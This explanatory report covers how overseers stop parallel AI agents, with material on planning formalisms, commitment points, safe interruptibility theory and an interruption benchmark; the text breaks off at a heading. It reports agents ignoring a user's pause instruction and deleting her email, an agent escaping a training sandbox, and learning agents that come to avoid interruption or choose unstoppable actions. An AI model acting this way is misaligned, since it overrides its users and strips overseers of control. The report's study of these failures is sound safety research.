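# Oversight lag and actions that cannot be interrupted: how parallel AI agents outrun a stop command

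## Actions that take time, parallel agents and the overseer

Software agents that run on large language models edit files, send email, move money and change server settings for their users. Many of these tasks take minutes or hours. A person who sees the work go wrong can order a stop, but the agents keep working until the order takes effect, and some actions they have already started cannot be interrupted. Running several agents at once makes the problem worse, because several actions are then in progress when the stop is ordered.

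A small case from February 2026 shows how a single user can struggle to stop agents. Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, had given OpenClaw, an agent program that runs on the user's own computer, access to her email. The workflow had worked well for weeks in a test inbox. Goldman (2026) reported that in her real inbox, the agents deleted mail and ignored her instruction to pause and ask for confirmation first. Yue could not stop them from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted them. In a message that IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces, she told the agent that it had stopped only once she killed all the processes on the machine. Goldman writes that the agents deleted the entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident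 record with a machine-written summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

Deleting one email takes an instant, but the whole run of deletions lasted long enough for Yue to notice it, try her phone and reach the computer. Killing the processes could protect only the mail the agent had not yet deleted. AI companies face the same delay, even with far better tools. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI needed two and a half hours to halt an agent that had reached the internet from a training sandbox.

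### The basic terms

A *durative action* takes time, and the world can change between its start and its end. Copying a large database is one, and so is a bank transfer that takes two days to clear. The action is *in flight* from its start until its end. Every action takes some time, even turning on a light, which Smith (2011) notes in *The Case for Durative Actions* that people treat as instantaneous although a complex process lies behind it. Whether to treat an action as durative therefore depends on whether anything that matters can happen while it is in flight. A great deal can happen during a database migration, but usually nothing that matters can happen while a light is turning on.

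The *overseer* is the person or system entitled to stop, reject or reverse what agents do. This includes an automatic monitor with the authority to halt a deployment, but not a colleague who merely sees the fault. An overseer may lack the means to act. Yue was entitled to stop her agents but couldn't do it from her phone. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how law should govern the interruption of AI agents, also describes the opposite problem, in which the person best placed to act lacks the necessary permissions and the system has nothing like the red button on an escalator, which anyone present can press. In another of its scenarios, the stop is available and required by the rules, but nobody uses it, as when a pilot continues an unstable approach instead of going around.

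Agents work *in parallel* when their actions overlap in time, and actions that run in parallel as part of the same task are *siblings*. A single agent can produce siblings by starting several tools at once. An agent that does one thing after another has at most one action running when a stop command arrives. Ten agents may have ten, each at a different stage, so the same command can arrive in time to stop some actions and too late to stop others.

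Even a single agent can have several operations under way when a stop command arrives. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) examines the harness, the program that runs a language model's tools and returns the results to the model, and describes a stop as a race against running tools, retries, approval requests and helpers. It recommends testing the stop in six separate phases, including the middle of a tool's run and the wait before a retry. For two of the phases, it recommends thirty repetitions each, because small differences in timing can change the outcome.

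An overseer who finds an action in flight, or already finished, has three remedies. The first is to *cancel* it, which means stopping an in-flight action before its commitment point so that the main effect never happens. The commitment point is the moment after which no command available to the agent or the overseer can prevent the main effect. For example, a sender can cancel an email by removing it from the outbox before it goes out.

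Software uses the word more loosely. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls that current agent software offers:

- A2A, a protocol through which agents hand tasks to one another, lets an operator cancel one task at a time. It attempts the cancellation, "but success is not guaranteed", and it has no command that cancels everything.
- In AutoGen, a Microsoft framework, a cancellation reaches asynchronous tools and kills running code executors, while synchronous tools and the current message carry on to their end.
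- In Semantic Kernel, also from Microsoft, agents that have already received their messages continue after the operator cancels the joint run.

*Airlock* concludes that stopping work under way is mostly cooperative, in that the running code has to detect the request and stop itself. Only killing the process forces it to stop, and Yue ended up doing that. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) measured several frameworks and likewise found that cancellations and timeouts can leave work running. A request to cancel therefore counts as a cancellation only if it kept the action's main effect from happening.

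*Rollback* restores an earlier recorded state as if the later steps had not happened. It can undo only changes to what was recorded. An operator can return a database to last night's copy, but restoring the sender's mailbox does not remove a message from the recipient's. When rollback cannot undo an effect, the remaining option is a *compensating action*, a new action that counteracts a committed one without erasing it. After a refund, for example, the customer's statement shows both the payment and the refund, and the customer went without the money in between. Database researchers based the saga on this idea. A saga splits a long task into steps that commit one by one and pairs each step with a compensating action.

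### The durative action in PDDL2.1

Research on automated planning needed an exact account of actions that take time well before language-model agents existed. Its common notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A modeller uses it to write down which actions exist, when each applies and what each changes, and a search program, the planner, looks for a combination that reaches a given goal. The version for the planning competition of 2002 added time. Fox and Long (2011), in *PDDL2.1*, define its durative actions and illustrate them with a crane that loads cargo onto a truck:

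| Part of the action | When it applies | Loading a truck |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | fixed, or within bounds | 5 time units |
| Start conditions | immediately before the start | truck and cargo are at the location; the crane is empty |
| Start effects | at the start | the crane holds the cargo; the cargo has left its place |
| Invariant ("over all") | at every instant between start and end | the truck stays at the location |
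| End conditions | immediately before the end | the crane holds the cargo |
| End effects | at the end | the cargo is in the truck; the crane no longer holds it |

An action that starts at t₀ and ends at t₁ must satisfy lb ≤ t₁ − t₀ ≤ ub, where lb and ub are the lower and upper bounds on its duration. The invariant must hold throughout the open interval (t₀, t₁), which excludes both endpoints, so the truck may drive off at the instant the loading ends. "The crane holds the cargo" is a start effect and an end condition but not an invariant, so another action could use the crane in the meantime, provided the crane holds the cargo again at the end.

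An action can change facts only at its start or end. For example, "the cargo is in the truck" switches from false to true at t₁. In the fuller version of the language, numbers can also change continuously during an action, as an aircraft's fuel does during a flight. The 2002 competition left this version out because planners could not yet handle it. In the simpler version, numbers also change in a single step at an endpoint. In Fox and Long's example, a cheque takes three days to deposit. The account balance changes only at the end, and other actions may read it during the three days.

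Planners treat the start and end of a durative action as instantaneous actions. Bajada, Fox and Long (2021), in *Efficient Temporal Piecewise-Linear Numeric Planning with Lazy Consistency Checking*, use the established name "snap actions" for them. Splitting each durative action this way lets a planner overlap two actions or place one inside another, but the planner must also keep track of which actions it has started. In their formulation, a state is a tuple ⟨F, V, P, Q, C⟩ of the facts that are true, the bounds on the numeric values, the plan so far, the list of running durative actions, and the timing constraints. Q formally represents the actions in flight.

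### What happens to an action once begun

PDDL2.1 has no construct for aborting an action. Its grammar gives a durative action only parameters, a duration, conditions and effects. To check a plan, Fox and Long insert a test of the action's invariant midway between each pair of successive changes while the action runs. If the truck leaves during loading, the test fails and the whole plan is invalid. The action is not interrupted partway, so the model has no state for a half-loaded truck.

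Fox and Long state that a durative action, once started, relies on a commitment "to follow it through to completion". They also require every valid plan to contain the end of each action it starts, even when only the start was useful. Their example is a match lit in a dark basement to find a coin. The goal is met as soon as the coin is in hand, but the match must still go out within the plan, because its end could disrupt something else the plan relies on.

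The match can burn for any time above zero and below five units, so the planner can put it out early. This resembles an abort, but the shortened action still ends in the regular way, with all its end effects. If a bank payment worked like this, ending it early would make the money arrive sooner instead of cancelling the payment.

Bacchus (2011), in *The Power of Modeling*, objected to flexible durations and proposed a separate action for the early ending. In his example, a match burns for a fixed five time units and goes out at the end if it is still burning. A second action, blowing it out, makes "burning" false earlier, so the scheduled end has no effect. A payment can be made cancellable in the same way. Submitting it marks it as pending, the money moves at the end only if the mark is still there, and a cancel action removes the mark. PDDL2.1 can express this because it allows effects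 that depend on a condition at the end, but the modeller has to write it separately for each action, and an action without a matching cancel action runs to its end.

Fox and Long concede that PDDL2.1 also cannot represent a spontaneous event in the surroundings cutting a stretch of change short. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (Fox and Long, 2011) describes their later language, PDDL+, which splits a durative action into three parts: a start, a process that changes quantities over time, and a stop. The start and stop can each be an action of the agent or an event in the world. Their example of a planetary lander shows that checking only the start and stop can miss what happens in between. In one plan, the lander's battery begins at 45% charge and falls to its lowest point, about 20%, at 2.95 hours after dawn, when none of the lander's activities starts or ends.

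*A Logical Semantics for PDDL+* (2021) treats this start-process-stop model as the successor to the durative action because many domains have interactions too complex for durative actions. Smith, writing from NASA about PDDL2.1, had already objected to the underlying idea. A spacecraft turns by firing its thrusters briefly, coasting for perhaps several minutes, and firing them again to end the rotation. Physically, this is a start, a process and a stop, but the builders may have made turning a single operation with no separate command to end it. A model with a separate stop action would then include a control that the agent does not have.

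Smith's point seems more useful for oversight, whatever its merits for planning. An action may be physically possible to interrupt even when no available command can interrupt it. An overseer needs to know which commands the system accepts while the action runs, and these vary from action to action. A program that sends messages one after another can stop between any two of them, while someone who has submitted a payment has only the options the bank offers.

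### A product release with three agents

Suppose a company gives a product release to three agents, which all start at minute 0. The release is already faulty, but nobody knows it yet.

Agent A migrates a database. The migration takes 20 minutes, and the agent deletes the old copy at minute 12. Agent B sends 6,000 notices to customers at 10 a second, which takes 10 minutes if uninterrupted. Agent C submits a payment at minute 2. The bank accepts a cancellation until minute 5, and the payment becomes final at minute 30. The overseer is a human operator with an alarm system.

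| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | All three agents start; the release is already faulty |
| 2 | C submits the payment |
| 3 | The fault is first observable |
| 4 | The alarm reaches the operator |
| 5 | The bank stops accepting a cancellation |
| 7 | The operator decides to stop the release |
| 7.5 | The stop is in force |
| 10 | B would send its last notice |
| 12 | A would delete the old copy |
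| 20 | A would finish the migration |
| 30 | The payment is final |

The oversight lag is the time from when a fault first becomes observable to when the overseer's stop takes effect. Here it is 4.5 minutes, from minute 3 to minute 7.5.

Agent A's migration does not fit into a single PDDL2.1 action, because the deletion at minute 12 happens between the action's start and end. Smith and Bacchus both criticised this limitation of the language. A modeller would have to split the migration into a 12-minute action that ends with the deletion and an 8-minute action for the rest. Agent B's work can be modelled as either 6,000 very short actions or one long action that steadily increases a number. Agent C's payment resembles the three-day cheque, but with a cancel action available only for the first three minutes.

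When the stop reaches the agents at minute 7.5, the operator can still cancel A's migration because the old copy exists and will not be deleted for another 4.5 minutes. B has sent 4,500 notices in 450 seconds, with 1,500 still unsent. The operator can no longer cancel C's payment because the bank's cancellation window closed 2.5 minutes earlier, although the payment will not be final for another 22.5 minutes.

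## What it means for an action to be interruptible

When the stop took effect at minute 7.5, the operator could still cancel agent A's migration, and most people would call the migration interruptible for that reason. Researchers and engineers use the word more widely, for at least four separate properties:

- The action *accepts a stop*. Someone can give a command that ends it early, and the command works.
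- The stop leaves an *acceptable state*. Whatever the action has half done by then causes no serious harm.
- The agent has *no reason to avoid* the stop. It gains nothing by arranging its work so that nobody can interrupt it.
- The agent *copes* with the interruption. It takes in the new instruction and deals sensibly with the work it has already done.

In a hypothetical example, an agent moves customer records from an old database to a new one. The operator can kill it at any instant, so it accepts a stop. But a kill may leave a record half written. The agent has also learned to run at night, when nobody is there to kill it, and after a restart it copies every record twice.

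Small changes to this agent can make any one of the other properties hold alone. If it never touched the old records and added each new one in a single step, halting it at any instant would be harmless, but it would still ignore stop commands, run at night and copy records twice. Better training could remove the advantage of working at night without fixing any other fault. The agent could also resume perfectly after a power cut and follow changed instructions, but still ignore stop commands, prefer to work at night and leave half-written records visible to customers until it restarts.

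### Accepting a stop

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. The usual model, a Markov decision process (MDP), divides time into steps. At each step the agent observes the current state, picks an action and receives a reward, so an operator can always step in before the agent picks its next action.

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, describe actions that last many time steps, which they call options. An option consists of the states in which the agent may start it, a rule for choosing each step, and a condition for ending. Walking to a door is an option because the agent can start anywhere in the room, use the rule to choose each step, and end at the door.

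An agent can finish every option it starts, or it can check at each time step whether to continue. Continuing the current option o from state s is worth Q(s, o), and choosing again among the options is worth V(s). Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent that leaves an option whenever Q(s, o) < V(s) does at least as well, on average, as one that finishes it. For example, if a robot heading for a far door passes a nearer exit, and continuing is worth 6 while choosing again is worth 8, leaving gains 2. The first time the agent leaves an option early, it exchanges a lower expected value for a higher one and then follows its old rule, and the same reasoning applies each later time. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*, extended this kind of interruption to agents that maximise their average reward per step instead of a sum in which later rewards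 count for less.

This is useful for efficiency, but it helps an overseer very little. The agent leaves an option when its own estimates favour leaving, and an overseer usually orders a stop because those estimates are wrong. An agent that wrongly rates deleting mail as its best option will never find a better one to switch to. The theorem also assumes that the agent can leave at any tick, so it doesn't apply to a payment that the bank will no longer cancel.

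Agents written in belief-desire-intention (BDI) languages have often lacked a way to stop an action partway through. In these languages, a programmer writes an agent as a set of beliefs, goals and ready-made plans. Engineers have used them to control satellites and robot arms that process nuclear waste, where a single action can take a long time. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) report in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* that most of these languages handle such an action in one of two ways. Either the whole agent is idle until the action ends, so it can neither notice a reason to stop nor send the command, or the agent starts a process and the programmer has to write code to keep track of it.

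Stringer and colleagues favour a proposal by Dennis and Fisher that gives each action explicit conditions for success, failure and abort. The abort condition is for an action that is still running but needs to end. While the action runs, the agent suspends the goal it serves and watches for any of the three conditions. When one is met, the agent resumes the goal or makes a new plan. PDDL2.1 lacks this mechanism.

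Watching an action is easier than stopping it, though. In Stringer and colleagues' example, a Mars rover drives between waypoints, and the agent flags a failure if the drive uses too much time or energy. The monitoring procedure they outline then marks the action as failed and calls for a new plan, but it includes no command to stop the rover.

### What the stop leaves behind

Machine builders have dealt with this problem for decades, since cutting the power is not always the safest way to stop a machine. If a crane is lifting scrap metal with an electromagnet, cutting the power drops the load. The standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, therefore defines three categories of stop. The software equivalents in the table are rough analogies and are not part of the standard.

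| Stop category | What the controls do | Rough software equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power to the moving parts at once | Kill the process |
| 1 | Bring the machine to a halt under power, then cut the power | Let the agent finish the current write and close its files, then end the process |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a halt and leave the power on | Pause the agent but keep its logins and connections open |

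An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because category 2 leaves a machine that can start moving again, much as a paused agent with working logins can resume. The choice between 0 and 1 is harder. A controlled halt (category 1) avoids the dropped load, but it takes longer and relies on controls that may be faulty. Summer Yue's agents had already ignored an instruction to pause and ask first, so asking them to wind down was unlikely to help. Killing the processes also did little harm, because stopping a run of deletions partway is no worse than letting it finish.

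Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses the same concern. It requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that an overseer can interrupt them, through a stop button or a similar procedure, and the system can "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state. The meaning is fairly clear for a robot arm, but less clear for agent C, which has submitted a payment, because the agent can halt correctly while the bank continues to process the payment. Since the wording refers to the state of the system, a provider could read it as excluding the payment.

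Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, calls a plan abortable if the agent can readily switch it to having very little net impact on the world. In his example, an AI builds self-replicating nanomachines to paint a car pink. A shutdown button would switch off the AI but leave the nanomachines running, whereas an abort button would also make the nanomachines destroy themselves, with hardly any further work by the AI. The AI must build the means of aborting into the nanomachines from the start, because nobody can add it after pressing the button.

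Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a formal version of what a good shutdown requires. Their model is a chain of events. The agent acts, the human decides whether to request a shutdown (H = 0), the agent decides whether to obey, the system shuts down (S = 0) or keeps running, and the human ends up with some utility U. A shutdown counts only if any subagents have shut down as well. They set three conditions:

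- *Obedience*: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The system shuts down whenever the human requests it. The "do" means that this must hold even for a request the human would not normally have made.
- *Vigilance*: the human requests a shutdown whenever, on the information available, letting the agent continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down.
- *Caution*: E[U given a shutdown] ≥ 0, where zero stands for a neutral outcome. Shutting the agent down must not leave the human worse off than that.

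If all three conditions hold, the expected value of the outcome for the human is at least zero. Obedience means that the agent shuts down when the human requests it, and vigilance implies that when the human makes no request, continuing is at least as good as shutting down would have been. The expected value is therefore no lower than that of always shutting down, which is at least zero because of caution.

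The caution condition concerns the consequences of stopping an agent. Without it, an agent could obey every request and hide nothing, yet still escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt mention a system that runs an electricity network. Switching it off directly may be dangerous, so the human has good reason never to press the stop button, even though it works.

Caution is a weaker requirement than abortability in one respect. An agent that had planted a thousand trees before its shutdown could pass Carey and Everitt's test, since the trees do no harm, but it would fail Yudkowsky's, since the trees remain. Caution also depends only on the average outcome. If 99 shutdowns in 100 leave a value of +1 and the other leaves −50, the average is +0.49 and the agent counts as cautious. Carey and Everitt assume that U already reflects any aversion to such risks, so whoever specifies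 U has the difficult task of building that aversion in.

The value of a stop also changes as an action proceeds. If the operator stops agent A's migration at minute 7.5, the company still has its old database. At minute 13 the old copy is gone and the new one is incomplete, so letting the migration finish may be the better choice even though the release is faulty. In that case a vigilant human would have no reason to request a stop, so the same action can satisfy the caution condition at one minute and violate it a few minutes later.

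Nobody can calculate caution exactly without knowing what the human values. Carey and Everitt point to training methods that partly substitute for a full account of those values by pushing an agent towards small or reversible effects. An agent trained this way might keep the old database until the new one works.

### No reason to avoid the stop

A learning agent can come to avoid interruptions without anyone intending it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and the owner then shuts the robot down and carries it inside to keep it dry, so it gets no reward for the trip. This lowers the average reward for an outdoor trip to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the owner still wants the boxes carried in.

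Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of a feature of its surroundings. In their model, an agent with the policy π (its rule for choosing actions) picks action a after history h with probability

θ·I(h)·π_INT(a|h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a|h).

Here I(h) is between 0 and 1 and indicates whether an interruption is due after that history, for example because an operator has pressed a button. π_INT is the policy that takes over during the interruption, such as stopping all movement. The factor θ caps the probability that the interruption takes effect. It must start below 1 because an agent that is always interrupted in some situation never learns what works there. It then rises towards 1 during training.

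They call a learner *safely interruptible* if, for any interruption rule and any takeover policy, some such rising sequence of θ lets it learn to act as well as possible in a world without further interruptions. The agent can be interrupted many times in training and still learn the task as if it had never been interrupted.

Whether a learning algorithm is safely interruptible can depend on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the value of each action in each state. After each step, both update their estimate using the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Q-learning bases that value on the best available next action, so a forced action does not lower it. Sarsa bases it on the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions can lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, given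 enough exploration, and that Sarsa is not. They make Sarsa safely interruptible by having it use the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

In a small example from their proof, each reward counts half as much as the one before. An agent can repeat a safe action that gives a reward of 0.9, for a total value of 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Or it can move to a second state and get 1 every time, for a total of 2. An operator can interrupt it only in the second state. If interruptions take effect there at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays where nobody can interrupt it, and gets 0.2 less than the best it could do without interruptions.

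The same arithmetic applies to the choice between a task that someone can stop and one that nobody can. In a simplified example invented for this report, a task is worth 10 to the agent if it finishes and nothing if someone interrupts it, which happens 30% of the time. Its expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The agent could instead do the work in one block that can't be stopped, with a slightly poorer result worth 8. An agent that maximises expected value would choose the block whenever the chance of interruption, p, is above 20%, because 10 × (1 − p) is then less than 8. The value of 8 doesn't account for any harm that the overseer would have interrupted the task to prevent.

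A safely interruptible learner does better here. It values the stoppable task at 10, as if nobody would ever interrupt the task, so it picks that task over the block.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues found in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that this solution does not carry over to several learners. In their example, two self-driving cars learn while driving along a narrow road, Adam's in front and Bob's behind. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars and reduces their reward. He never brakes when Bob is close behind, because he fears a collision, so Bob's car learns to follow closely. Adam's brakes still work, but he is now afraid to use them when he needs to slow down for snow. Giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm would not prevent this, because each car also learns from interruptions to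 the other.

Orseau and Armstrong's definition also becomes hard to apply when several agents are learning. It compares what an agent has learned with the best policy, but each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, and many learning methods never settle on a policy. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility* by the learning process instead of its end point. Interruptions must not prevent the agents from trying every action in every state again and again. The likelihood of interruptions must also not affect the next update to an estimate, given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action.

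Agents that see everyone's actions and record a value for each combination can meet this definition, but ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations to evaluate in every state. Agents that record values only for their own actions do not meet it, even in a trivial game where two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. If the operator keeps forcing the second agent to choose 1, which that agent already rates higher, the first agent learns that choosing 0 rarely earns a point, but it cannot tell that the operator is the cause.

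El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by signaling every agent when any agent has been interrupted, so that all of them can leave that step out of their learning. However, if an operator independently interrupts each of ten agents in 5% of steps, the agents have to discard about 40% of all steps.

### Why long actions weaken these guarantees

El Mhamdi and colleagues write that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". The measurements in *Stop Means Stop*, in which work carried on after a cancellation, suggest otherwise for today's agent software. The theory of safe interruptibility takes a working switch as given, and actions that take time put this assumption under strain. The argument has four premises:

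1. In Orseau and Armstrong's model, an interruption changes how the agent picks its next action.
2. It therefore does nothing to an action the agent has already picked.
3. A durative action may fill many minutes after a single pick.
4. Safe interruptibility does not penalise an agent for picking long actions.

It follows that an agent can be safely interruptible and still spend most of its time in actions that nobody can stop.

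The first two premises follow from the formula. Carey and Everitt assume something similar when they treat their single shutdown decision as a snapshot of a process in which the system can shut down at every moment.

The toy case supports the fourth premise if the numbers change slightly. Suppose the uninterruptible block is worth 11 instead of 8, because the agent saves time by not checking for stop commands. A safely interruptible learner compares 11 with 10 and picks the block. It gains nothing from evading the overseer and picks the block because it is faster, but the overseer still loses the ability to stop the work.

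The third premise is the easiest to dispute. A modeller can divide any action into short steps, so a 20-minute migration becomes 1,200 one-second steps with a chance to interrupt before each. For some work, such as agent B's notices, this is a complete answer.

Cutting time into smaller steps does not help with agent C's payment. The 25 minutes between the bank's deadline and the final transfer could become 1,500 one-second steps, and an interruption could take over the agent at every one of them. But after the commitment point, the takeover policy has no action that affects the payment. Smaller steps give the overseer more moments to act, which helps only if some available action can still make a difference at those moments.

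Splitting an action into smaller steps can also make the result of a stop worse. A database often writes a set of changes as one indivisible unit so that they are never left half finished. If an engineer splits that unit so that it can be stopped at more points, a stop can leave some of the changes made and others not.

The proofs are weaker for irreversible actions. Orseau and Armstrong's result for Q-learning assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, but once agent A has deleted the only old copy, it can't get back to the state in which the copy existed. For settings without a way back, Orseau and Armstrong compare the learner with an ideal agent that starts from the same history. This allows a proof, but the learner can make an irreversible mistake and still meet this standard, because the ideal agent also starts after the mistake.

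Discarding interrupted steps, as El Mhamdi and colleagues do, also becomes riskier. Their proof requires that, for a given state and action, the chance of an interruption does not depend on how the action turns out. That is reasonable for an instantaneous action, since any interruption comes before the outcome. But an operator who stops a migration at minute 8 has usually seen it going wrong. If the agents discard these cases, they learn mostly from the migrations that went well and overestimate how safe migrations are.

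The overseer needs an agent that prepares for a stop, not just one that doesn't avoid it. Carey and Everitt compare two older methods that differ on this point. *Utility indifference* gives the agent a compensating reward when someone orders a shutdown, so the agent neither gains nor loses from the order. But the agent then makes its early decisions as if no shutdown could happen, and has no reason to preserve a way to stop. In the toy case, it would compare 11 with 10 and pick the uninterruptible block.

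*Causal indifference*, which Taylor proposed in 2016, has the agent plan both for receiving a shutdown order and for not receiving one, while ignoring any influence it has over which occurs. The agent's total score is its reward if no order comes plus its score if one does, with a penalty k subtracted if it fails to shut down when ordered. The stoppable task scores 10 + 0 and the block scores 11 − k, so the agent picks the stoppable task whenever k is above 1. The method still gives the agent no incentive to keep the human properly informed, and someone has to choose a penalty large enough to outweigh whatever the agent gains from a faster way of doing the task.

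Orseau and Armstrong discuss this problem in their conclusion, with the example of an agent that someone interrupts every night at 2 a.m. They want the agent to arrange its current tasks so that the interruption does little damage, and they write that this may need a completely different solution.

### Coping with an interruption

The agents in these proofs are mostly tables of numbers, but researchers can also interrupt agents built on language models and observe what they do. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Users Change Their Mind*, using a benchmark called InterruptBench. They took 165 tasks from an existing test of agents that use websites, including a shop, a forum, a map and a site for sharing code. For each task, a language model rewrote the request to be incomplete, wrong or too restrictive, and wrote a later message from the user correcting it. The researchers checked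 that each message was necessary for its task.

The researchers first let the agent work on the flawed request without interruption and counted its actions. Then they replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted the user's message and let the agent continue. Whatever it had already done on the website remained. The table gives the share of tasks that ended as the user finally wanted, calculated from the paper's case counts. The figures in brackets are for runs without the message.

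| Model | Missing detail added | Mistake corrected | Extra condition dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

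All the agents made some use of the message, but the best still failed nearly half the tasks. The models are from 2025, so the gap between the bracketed and unbracketed figures is probably more informative than the success rates. The comparison also lacks a run in which the agent has the correct request from the start, so nobody can tell how many failures came from the interruption and how many from tasks that were too hard for the model.

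When the user's message dropped a condition, between 5 and 10 of the 165 tasks failed even though the same model had completed them without the message. Most of the agents' successes came within about ten actions after the message. When the user added a detail, the average number of actions hardly changed, but some models wrote much more text. Haiku produced about 1,700 extra tokens (word fragments) per task, compared with about 140 for Opus.

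The timing of the message also mattered, at least for Opus, which succeeded in 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four fifths of the way through. This suggests that Opus could use its earlier work. Zou and colleagues report that smaller models did worse when the message came later, but that finding is shaky because their table has identical results for Haiku and DeepSeek at three of the four positions, probably through a copying error.

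One of their examples shows how an agent can understand a message and still fail. A user asks for a comparison of walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, and the agent enters a starting point in the map and requests the route. The user then gives a different starting point. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the change but leave the old starting point in the form and report times for the old route. In the successful run, it changes the form and requests the route again before answering. An agent running several durative actions has more to correct, since each action may still be following the old instruction.

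InterruptBench does not include that harder case. Every message arrives between two actions, when no action is running, and asks the agent to continue with a changed task. An agent that halted on receiving one would be scored as a failure.

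## The commitment point: when an action can no longer be called off

Agent C's payment reached its commitment point at minute 5, when the bank stopped accepting cancellations, long before the money moved.

To find the commitment point of any action, someone has to decide which effect is the main one and list the commands that exist. Let E be the effect, and let K be the set of commands, each with the times at which the agent or the overseer can give it. The commitment point is then

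c(E, K) = the latest time t at which some command in K, given at t, would keep E from happening.

The definition needs the word "latest" because a command that can cancel an action may become unavailable and then available again. Suppose a bank will send a payment at noon tomorrow and accepts cancellations by phone from 9 am to 5 pm. A customer who notices a mistake at 8 pm tonight can't cancel the payment until 9 am, but the commitment point is still noon tomorrow.

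Adding a command to K can move the commitment point later or leave it unchanged, but never move it earlier. For example, an operator might realize that emptying the company's account could make C's payment bounce. That is another command, and if it works, the commitment point was later than everyone believed. The formula also gives the commitment point for a single party if K contains only the commands that party can issue.

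An action can still fail after its commitment point, but the company can no longer make it fail. For example, the bank may reject C's payment at minute 20 because the supplier has closed its account.

### Start, end, visibility and harm

The table lists the commitment point alongside four other moments in the product release. The main effects are that the old database is lost, one notice arrives and the money is transferred.

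| | A: migration | B: a single notice | C: payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Minute 0 | B sends it | Minute 2 |
| Commitment point | Minute 12, when A deletes the old copy | B sends it | Minute 5 |
| End | Minute 20 | Moments later | Minute 30 |
| Effect becomes visible | Someone looks for the old copy | The customer opens the notice | The supplier checks its balance |
| Harm occurs | An order is missing from the new database | The customer acts on false information | The company is short of money for wages |

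PDDL2.1 gives an action a start and an end but no commitment point between them. In Bacchus's method for making a payment cancellable, the cancel action works until the money moves, so the commitment point is at the end of the payment. For a notice, the commitment point is practically at the start.

The effect can also become visible before the commitment point. The supplier's banking app might show C's payment as pending at minute 3, while the company can still withdraw it. Some harm can come early too. If the migration slows the company's shop from minute 0, customers may leave long before A deletes anything. An overseer therefore can't use the presence or absence of visible damage to judge whether there is still time to stop the action.

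### One email, several commitment points

The sender can delete an email while it waits in the outbox. Once the sender's server has passed it to the recipient's server, the sender usually cannot stop it from arriving, but an administrator on the recipient's side may still be able to remove it from the mailbox. After the recipient has read the email, deleting it no longer keeps its contents from them.

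Whether an email has been queued, sent or read thus matters differently for two effects: the message leaving the company and the recipient learning its contents. Further effects may follow. If the email contained a password, misuse reaches its commitment point only when someone logs in, so the company can still prevent it by changing the password after the recipient has read the email.

Agent B's 6,000 notices have the same ambiguity. The effect "at least one customer gets a false notice" is committed almost at minute 0, while "every customer gets one" is committed only when B sends the last notice at minute 10. At minute 7.5 the operator is too late to prevent the first effect but still has time to prevent the second, so whether B's action "can still be stopped" depends on which effect is meant.

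### Who holds the command

In share trading, it is unusually clear which commands belong to which party. A trading algorithm sends orders to an exchange, where each waits until it matches an order from the other side. The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, require an investment firm to have a "kill functionality" to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue it trades on. The European Securities and Markets Authority, ESMA (2017), describes the same duty. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order.

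The requirement covers only unexecuted orders. If a faulty algorithm has ordered 1,000 shares and the exchange has matched 300, the kill function cancels the remaining 700, but the firm still owns the 300. The firm can take a compensating action by selling them at whatever price the market then offers. Even if the kill function works perfectly, the firm can still hold a ruinous position immediately after using it.

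An exchange can cancel more than a trading firm can. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges and other trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders, for instance when the member can't do so for technical reasons, and to cancel or revoke completed transactions after certain malfunctions of the venue's own systems. A trade can therefore pass the firm's commitment point while the exchange can still reverse it. But the power to revoke covers the venue's faults, so a firm can't count on it when its own algorithm goes wrong.

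### Payments that cannot be recalled

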